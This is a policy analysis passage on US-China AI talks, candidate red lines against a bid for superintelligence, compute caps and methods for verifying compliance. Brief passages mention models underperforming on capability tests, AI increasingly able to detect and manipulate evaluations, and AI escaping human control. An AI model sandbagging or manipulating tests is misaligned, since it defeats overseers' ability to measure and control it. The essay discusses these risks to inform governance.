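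It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. It had not happened by 17 November, when EconoTimes described it as still to come. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither Xinhua's account of their meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards describe a session of the dialogue. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a session or any results from one. Since the September texts promised only an "exchange", either government could say the presidents' conversation counted as one. Trump and Xi should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

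### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

The name of the SI Dialogue is not evidence that Washington and Beijing are negotiating about superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", so in American documents "SI" covers even ordinary chatbots.

The White House said in September that China had also agreed to use the new term, Berkowitz reports. Chinese officials have not done so consistently. Their September text uses "AI" throughout. In the Chinese-language report on Shenzhen by Yang and Wang, Xi speaks of *rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence, while Trump hopes for cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng*, or super intelligence. The officials who prepared it seem to have translated Trump's term when reporting his remarks and kept their own for Xi's.

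If "super intelligence" covers all AI, anyone drafting an agreement on forbearance will need another name for what states agree not to pursue. Reports that the presidents discussed super intelligence also reveal very little. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had talked about it and had a strong interest in it, but nothing he said indicates that they talked about AI vastly better than humans.

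### What Trump and Xi want

Trump has changed his mind about guardrails more than once, but has never publicly proposed to Xi a limit on how capable AI may become. In May he was open to working on guardrails with China. On 24 September, as Xi began his visit to the White House, he rejected the idea. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he said that both leaders supported at least minimal guardrails, but they had not discussed what "minimal" meant. The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation to control or suppress AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

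Xi's position is more consistent. ABC News reports that at the White House in September he spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Taken literally, this would rule out an intelligence recursion. His statement is close to the joint statement imagined in the first section, and he leads one of the two countries that matter most.

The sentence is weak evidence because it came from a translated speech of welcome and goodwill, and Xi may have meant only that AI should be safe. In Shenzhen two months later, he said he wanted AI itself to stay under human control and did not refer specifically to its development. Neither he nor his officials have publicly explained what a company would have to stop doing. China's conduct doesn't suggest a wish to slow down either. Lee writes in her DigiChina comment that Beijing fears being exposed to powerful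 American cyber tools that it cannot use itself, which gives it a reason to want rules on misuse and crises. But it also sees AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, as a chance to leap ahead. She expects it to pursue both guardrails and faster innovation.

"Human control" is the closest thing American and Chinese officials have to a shared phrase. Bessent's "human judgment firmly in command" is close to Xi's wording. Negotiators who wanted to extend the promises about weapons to the development of AI could start by asking each side what human control would require of a laboratory.

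Chinese scholars disagree with Washington more about what would show good faith than about whether talks are worthwhile. The Fudan analysis treats the May summit as a step towards a shared understanding of "bottom lines" rather than a breakthrough. It regards chip sales as the most consequential and easily checked test of whether the two sides are sincere about AI talks. That test went badly in November, when Washington tightened its controls just before the presidents met. But chips are an awkward test of mutual forbearance, because a country also needs them to bid for superintelligence. Beijing would take larger sales as a sign of sincerity, while many in Washington would see them as help for a competitor that had promised nothing.

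Others in China put more weight on procedure. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said after the September summit that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). This hope is modest but reasonable, because officials who meet regularly may at least learn what the other side fears. There is little public evidence that they know this now.

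### Appeals from everyone else

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The text does not limit development, and The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

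Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal itself imposes no limits, because he only asked governments to negotiate. A framework might eventually include limits, but the United States and China would have to accept them.

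The Paris Call shows that several of the companies that could carry out a bid for superintelligence will sign a public text. But their promises cover testing and reporting, which a company can do while building the most powerful AI it can.

### Expectations and excuses

If the two governments had a tacit norm, each would expect the other to observe it. Their officials' remarks suggest they expect otherwise. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and in New York he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. He was planning for China to carry on. Trump said in September that China also wanted to leave AI where it is. If that is true, the two governments do share an expectation, but it is that neither will impose limits.

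Beijing has not publicly told Washington where it would draw a line on AI, either, though it has given public warnings about Taiwan. In May Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", as Liu reports, and in November he again cautioned Trump about it. He asked for communication and coordination on AI at the same November meeting. China may have threatened sabotage in private, but in public it has treated AI as a subject for cooperation.

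Trump and Bessent also make no excuses for the American lead in AI. They present it as an achievement, and Bessent justifies it by pointing to the danger of Chinese models, rather than by treating it as an exception to a rule that the United States otherwise accepts.

After the Beijing summit, a reporter asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi. Trump said that he had, that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too", according to CSIS. He treated hacking as normal between the two countries, whereas an official who thought it was forbidden might have denied it or pleaded special circumstances. His answer makes the threat of sabotage behind MAIM a little more believable, since each president apparently accepts that the other's hackers are at work. But it also suggests that negotiators who wanted to protect compliant states from sabotage could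 not rely on an existing norm against hacking.

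## What line could both sides recognise?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly told the other what it would treat as a bid for superintelligence. To write a limit down, they would first have to decide where in the development of AI to put it. They could name the outcome they fear, superintelligence itself, or an activity likely to lead to it, such as an intelligence recursion. They could also name a capability that testers can measure in a model, or an input such as computing power. Here is an imagined rule of each kind:

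| Kind of line | Imagined rule | When it takes effect | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Neither side will build superintelligence." | At the very end, perhaps too late | Deny that its system qualifies |
| Activity | "Neither side will let AI carry out AI research without human direction." | Late | Keep a few people nominally in charge |
| Measured capability | "Neither side will build a model that scores above 80 per cent on the agreed test of AI research." | Earlier, if the test is good | Make the model underperform, or improve it after the test |
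| Input | "Neither side will use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model." | Before the model exists | Find methods that need less computation |

### Naming the outcome or the activity

A ban on superintelligence would be easy to accept, because it would forbid only what the two governments fear and let both carry on with everything short of it. But it would be very hard to apply. The governments could argue for years about whether a system was "vastly" better than humans, or better at "nearly all" tasks. By the time a system plainly qualified, its owner might be too powerful to stop or might have lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that if a state threatened sabotage over a threshold as empty as "AGI", its rival would not know what to expect. Superintelligence is not much better as a threshold, though a treaty could open with it to explain the purpose of its more specific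 rules.

Their own example of a useful line is a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation by itself. They write that this would clearly warrant disruption. It is the nearest thing in AI to Schelling's "no gas", because research with nobody in charge seems different in kind from research in which people use AI as a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude today's AI-assisted research from their definition. A company could also keep selling chatbots while obeying a rule against recursion.

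The difficulty is the word "fully" in "fully autonomous". If one engineer reads a summary each morning and approves the next day's experiments, the research isn't fully autonomous, even if the engineer understands very little of it. A stricter rule could require people to choose the experiments or review the code, but it would forbid more of what companies want to do.

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, thinks this line is about the latest point at which a state could react. Under it, both governments would let companies use AI that writes software by itself. He fears that a state could very quickly turn such systems to developing a decisive weapon, such as one that disables a nuclear arsenal, so a rival would have to notice and respond almost at once. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Even if they are right,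 the rival would have less time than that, because it would first have to discover that the recursion had begun.

### Measuring what a model can do

A test score is more definite than a description, and testers can examine a model before anyone deploys it. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists capabilities that states might test for: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

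Abecassis has three objections. Models tend to improve at many things together, so a line that stopped developers from building better AI researchers would probably also stop them from building better programmers. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, so they could cross the line by accident. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and better software tools, so a model that was under the line in March could be over it in June.

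The tests are also getting less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk.

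In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks, mainly that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 model scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower, and so better, loss.

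A limit on loss could therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. It might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Pachocki proposed his limits for companies. States would have the further problem that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

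### Crossing the line by degrees

Abecassis also raises the problem of salami slicing, in which a state gets what it wants through steps too small to fight over. Each new AI model makes researchers a little faster, and no single improvement looks like a bid for superintelligence. Suppose AI does 60 per cent of a laboratory's research in January, 65 per cent in February and 70 per cent in March. A rival that tolerated 65 per cent would find it hard to justify an attack at 70, and it would face the same difficulty each month until AI did all the research.

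Anthropic has written down a threshold for automated research, and its experience is the best evidence so far of how such a line works in practice. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that it does "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate there would be without much help from AI, and that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly explains much of the difference. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power ninefold, through three times the computation and three times the efficiency, a doubled year would multiply it about 81-fold.

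Neither government has publicly said anything nearly as exact about AI. But even people who knew the evidence could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed its line. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below twofold in a private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past an early warning threshold.

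By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the company already had. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

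METR had far better access than a foreign government could expect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's line is at two, so the company may have crossed it or may still be just short of it.

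METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it could have helped other AI developers. This would be a bigger obstacle between states, since the government asking for the evidence would be the main competitor. A rival could not rely on published models either. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are counted.

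### What Anthropic's experience means for states

Anthropic could fairly easily announce that it had met its threshold, because nothing obliged it to stop. The policy calls for stronger security, fuller records of AI development, checks on its models' behaviour and published reports on risk. If the announcement had been likely to provoke a Chinese cyberattack, the company would have had every reason to insist that its figure was just below the threshold, at 1.97.

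Expected progress is an especially awkward basis for a rule between states. A company has good reason to count expected progress, because it can then take precautions before a dangerous model exists. But a forecast is a private judgement, so a government could comply simply by forecasting slow progress. Its rival would make its own forecast with worse information and more fear, and might sabotage a project over progress that was never going to happen. A rule that counted only observed progress would avoid this, but the two sides might then learn of a recursion only after it had started.

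A ban on fully autonomous research would also permit AI to help human researchers a great deal. Cotra estimates how much more productive AI must have made researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Progress depends on both computation and methods, so if computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up in methods. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she arrives at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

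She calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends on a simple model of research. But if it is roughly right, a laboratory can make its researchers ten times as productive without a recursion, because people still direct the work. METR (2026) had pointed out this gap earlier, objecting in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report that the company had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

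Salami slicing is a stronger objection to an unspoken line than to a written one. Schelling's commanders needed a river as their boundary because they could not talk. Negotiators can pick an arbitrary point on a smooth scale, as legislators do with speed limits, and the number matters because they agreed on it. A state that slightly exceeded the limit would still have broken its word, and its rival could object to that specific violation.

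They would need a quantity that both sides could measure, though. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how a company divides its computing power. A treaty could set a threshold for any of these. The share of research done by AI is closest to what the two governments would care about, but also the easiest to argue over. If a researcher has an idea and an AI writes the code, runs the experiment and interprets the result, there is no obvious way to say what percentage each contributed.

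### How a fixed cap loosens

Computation is easier to count. Developers measure training in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total depends on how many chips run, how fast and for how long, so a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed a cap. MIRI's draft treaty uses such caps.

The trouble is that the same number of operations produces a better model every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the computation. Suppose the United States and China capped training at 10²⁵ operations. After one year the cap would allow a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. After two years it would allow one that would have taken 6 × 6 × 10²⁵, or 3.6 × 10²⁶. To hold capability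 constant, they would have to divide the cap by six every year:

| Years after signing | What a fixed cap of 10²⁵ buys, in operations at the starting efficiency | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. After two years, the fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵ operations if efficiency improved only threefold a year, and 10²⁷ if it improved tenfold. A cap might slow the improvement, because researchers need computation to test their ideas, but AI might speed it up. If AI doubled the pace in Anthropic's sense, so that two years' gains came in one, the fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations after one year.

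Each government would also struggle to find out how fast the other's methods were improving, because companies keep them secret. A country with better methods could train a more capable model under the same cap, so it would have a reason to hide that advantage and argue against lowering the cap.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that better algorithms accounted for many of the recent gains, and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

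Those thresholds determine which developers a regulator supervises, whereas a cap between states would ban any training above it. Still, if the two governments had agreed a cap of 10²⁶ at the start of 2026, Anthropic could have trained most of that year's Claude models without breaking it.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest could have used more computation. He also roughly estimated that if Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's best models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the newest methods are about three times as efficient, an equally good model would still take 10²⁶. His inputs are guesses, but he is right that a cap can work for as long as the most dangerous models need more computation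 than it allows, a period that each gain in efficiency shortens.

A training cap also doesn't restrict the use of a model that already exists. A state with one model that is good at AI research could run thousands of copies of it without training anything bigger, which is how Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a recursion of AI improving AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent then goes to serving customers.

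Their limit would restrain the research and leave the chips in use. But somebody would still have to define what counts as research into capabilities. A fixed share also allows more research as a company adds chips. A company that cut the share of its chips used for this research from 66 to 20 per cent would be doing as much of it as before once it had 3.3 times as many chips.

### Drawing the line earlier

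Abecassis would move the line back to the manufacture of advanced chips, or to their concentration in data centres. Rivals would then try to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, instead of waiting to interrupt the last step. He thinks they could monitor and enforce this line in practice. A government could object to a data centre that was too big without knowing what a model could do or how much of the research AI was performing. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines. They write that if a line at recursion proves too late, the transparency they recommend could help states commit to lines with wider safety margins.

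A limit on chips has some of the same loopholes as a cap on training. Better methods allow a smaller data centre to do more, and a state could spread its chips over many sites. But a developer would reach the chip limit years before it was ready to attempt recursive self-improvement, so negotiators would have more time to tighten the rule.

The drawback is that states would give up much more than a bid for superintelligence. Abecassis acknowledges that his line would delay some other benefits of advanced AI. The chips that train a frontier model can also run it for customers, and hospitals, scientists and armies have uses for them. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no limit, about a third of the computation is used for purposes other than making AI more capable. A limit on chips could reduce that third, but a ban on recursion would not.

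A government might accept this sacrifice if it expects superintelligence to escape human control, but would not if it sees AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength. Both Washington and Beijing currently talk about AI more in the second way. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and China is building up its own chip industry.

An early line is also hard to defend by threats alone. Rendall and his co-authors doubted that either country would go to war over something that looked harmless, as a half-finished data centre does. A written agreement would help. If China had promised not to build data centres above a certain size and then started building one, the United States could treat the broken promise as evidence of the building's purpose, which its size alone would not reveal.

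### Can the line stay vague?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line agreed in advance. They point to the American threat of a nuclear response to a very destructive cyberattack. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

Vagueness has an advantage against salami slicing, because a state that knows exactly where the line is can go right up to it, while one that has to guess may stop well short. But the power grid is an easy case, because countries don't come close to destroying each other's grids in ordinary business and can stay away from the line wherever it is. AI companies try to automate more of their research every day, and both governments want the results. They could stay clear of a vague line only by giving up work that the other side might never have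 objected to. The fact that the grid is still running also doesn't prove that the threat protected it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is the law. Legislators often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and people still adjust their behaviour. Tax law relies on exact rules instead, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unusually fragile. This is a fair point about loopholes, and a cap of 10²⁵ operations would invite similar attempts to get around it.

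But "reasonable" works in domestic law because courts decide what it means, and after enough decisions people know roughly what is allowed. No court could do this for the United States and China unless both agreed to obey it. Without one, each government would interpret the word for itself and, under MAIM, enforce its own interpretation.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect dialogue to settle some of the questions a court might decide. States would start with ambiguous lines and keep explaining how they would respond to particular developments. If talking failed, the other side would learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. This is a sensible way to begin, and it offers a path to codification, because each explanation makes the line less vague and officials could write down what they had settled. But sabotage is a poor way to interpret an agreement. A company that believed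 it was complying would discover its mistake by being sabotaged, and its government would probably conclude that the other side had broken the agreement first.

Whether a text can be vague depends on its purpose. In a joint political statement, vagueness may be the only reason both sides can sign. Trump and Xi could probably agree tomorrow that AI development should remain under human control, since each could decide for himself what that required of his own companies. A government that wanted to object to something could still cite the statement as wording the other side had accepted. A treaty with inspectors has to be more precise, because they need to know what to count. A state accused of breaking a vague rule can also deny it in good faith, which makes it harder for other governments to take sides.

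Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its own rules. It says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge. Two rival governments would find it harder to agree on a judge, but they would also have to choose between a numerical threshold that goes out of date and a standard that somebody has to interpret.

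A treaty could use both a general rule and a numerical limit. It might forbid AI research without human direction, cap the computation for any one training run, and set up a joint commission to lower the cap and settle disputes about what "direction" means. If efficiency really improves sixfold a year, the commission would need to revise the cap at least annually, and whichever side was doing better under the existing cap could refuse. It would be safer for the cap to fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it, so that neither could block a reduction alone.

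## Could each side tell whether the other was complying?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap training runs and lower the cap every year. Each could learn a good deal about the other's compliance from outside, because large data centres, their power supply and chip shipments all leave traces. But satellites cannot show which algorithms a company uses, which models it has built but not released, or what its chips are computing.

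### What shows from outside

The easiest way to recognise a large data centre is by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this and other signs fade as a site gets smaller. It measures size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

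Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Foreign governments would also need the local utility to hand over the records.

Using sales records, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular data centres, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They say outsiders could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

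A small hidden site could break a cap on computation within a year. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁵ operations, the cap imagined in the last section, in 29 days. One thousand would take 290 days, and satellites would probably miss a site that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, has a cap of 10²⁴, which those thousand chips would pass in a month. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to find nearly all of these clusters by means other than satellites.

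A government could do other forbidden work, such as research on better algorithms, with even fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

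### How rivals have surprised each other

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM fails without better observation than either country can manage. His essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns against judging a rival mainly by its computing power, chips and data centres, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies were using. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

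This is good evidence that a government can misjudge a rival's methods. It is weaker evidence that a government could miss a bid for superintelligence, since R1 did not put China far ahead of anyone and a bid might need much more hardware than R1 did.

Arnold also doubts that spies could keep up with a sudden breakthrough or watch all the places where one might happen. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. He thinks spying is easier for China, because security at American companies is lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can examine.

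Spying can also alarm the country being watched. A hacker who copies a laboratory's files to check its progress has also stolen its research. The victim can't tell whether its rival wanted to check compliance or to advance its own research, so it has reason to hide more or plant false information.

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares the problem with earlier surprises. The Soviet Union shocked Americans in 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. American and British weather aircraft had detected its first atomic test, in 1949, using paper filters that trapped radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and needed more evidence. Superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of those particles. According to the essay, people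 are likely to recognise it gradually, and neither government is likely to know for certain when AI has begun improving itself.

### Why a good spy service raises false alarms

Even accurate intelligence can produce more false alarms than correct ones when breaches are rare. Suppose American agencies suspect 1,000 Chinese projects, of which 50 are breaking an agreed limit. The agencies catch 80 per cent of the real breaches and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the 950 innocent projects, which produces 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. An alarm is then right only about 30 per cent of the time.

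Suppose the agencies then run a second check on the flagged projects, equally accurate and independent of the first:

| | Real breaches flagged (of 50) | Innocent projects flagged (of 950) | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| After two checks | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

The second check makes an alarm much more trustworthy, but if the agencies act only when both checks agree, they miss 18 breaches instead of 10. The improvement also depends on the two checks going wrong for different reasons. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concluding that it is racing ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. Two agencies that both relied on the chip purchases would make the same mistake.

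A government might attack even on an alarm that had only a 30 per cent chance of being right. It has to compare the harm of sabotaging an innocent project with the harm of ignoring a real breach. At 30 per cent, sabotage has the lower expected harm if ignoring a breach would be more than 2.3 times as bad (0.7 divided by 0.3). A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to subjugate its country will think ignoring a breach many times worse.

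Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised this danger of premature sabotage as an objection to MAIM. Arnold adds that the fear could grow on both sides. If Beijing thinks Washington is about to attack because of a false alarm, it has a reason to attack first, and Washington, knowing this, has more reason to fear an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They think MAIM makes mistakes less likely by adding warnings, small first steps and inspections.

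They are right that a frightened government could attack without ever having heard of MAIM. But they also expect and want norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If that happened before the inspections were in place, governments would find it easier to act while they still had only weak evidence.

An agreement could reduce the danger even if spying did not improve, because governments could respond to an alarm by asking for an inspection instead of wrecking a data centre. An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time justifies an inspection far better than it justifies an attack. If the alarm was false, the inspection would inconvenience the innocent project for a few days.

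### Threatening what you can't see

How would a state get inspections before there was an agreement? As MIRI's Abecassis objected, demanding them under threat of sabotage is circular. The circle is easiest to see from Beijing's side:

1. Washington says it will sabotage any Chinese project that starts an intelligence recursion.
2. Beijing knows that Washington can't see inside Chinese laboratories, so it doubts that Washington would know when to act.
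3. Washington demands inspections so that it will know.
4. Beijing asks what happens if it refuses, and Washington can only repeat the threat that Beijing already doubted.

Washington could break the circle by attaching its threat to a refusal of inspection instead of to the recursion. It cannot observe a recursion, but it can find a 10-megawatt building, and it knows whether China has let anyone in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear inspection already includes something similar. A verifier can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation.

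Without an agreement, though, a refusal reveals very little, because any government might turn foreign inspectors away from its most valuable companies. It is reasonable to presume that a state refusing inspection is cheating only after it has promised to let inspectors in, so a written agreement makes the circle much easier to break.

Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think states will not hurry to set up verification without a strong reason, and that the prospect of mutual sabotage would give them one. This is plausible if both governments fear a false alarm, because each would then want to prove it was complying without the other having to force it.

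But a rival could use a list of a country's data centres, with the number of chips in each, to choose targets as well as to check compliance. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the state that provides it. MAIM makes this problem worse than usual, because it relies on each side's readiness to attack the sites it would be asking to inspect. Neither side is likely to open its sites without a promise that those that pass inspection won't be attacked.

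### The methods and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is and checking that the state has no undeclared computing. They describe six kinds of evidence, each of which might eventually be enough on its own: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They consider only rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In 2025 they expected that states could get round the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress.

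| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Chips added to or removed from a declared data centre | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute | Possible at once, given access |
| Location checks in chips | Chips moved somewhere else | Chips whose secret key somebody has copied | Needs more secure chips |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as permitted work | Training that was already running when inspectors recorded "normal" use | Tested in an experiment |
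| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Traffic that bypasses the tap | Mostly designs |
| Re-running declared work | False reports about what the chips did | Work on undeclared chips | Needs computers both sides trust |
| AI code review | Banned research in the code it examines | Code that a company withholds | Needs an AI both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind | Small, loyal teams | Could start soon |

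### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes any.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world, signing each answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. This would make many visits unnecessary, and it would only have to reveal the chip's approximate location. But if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against this.

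New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that three companies make the necessary memory, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new chip. They would need to visit Chinese factories too, since China is making more of its own chips.

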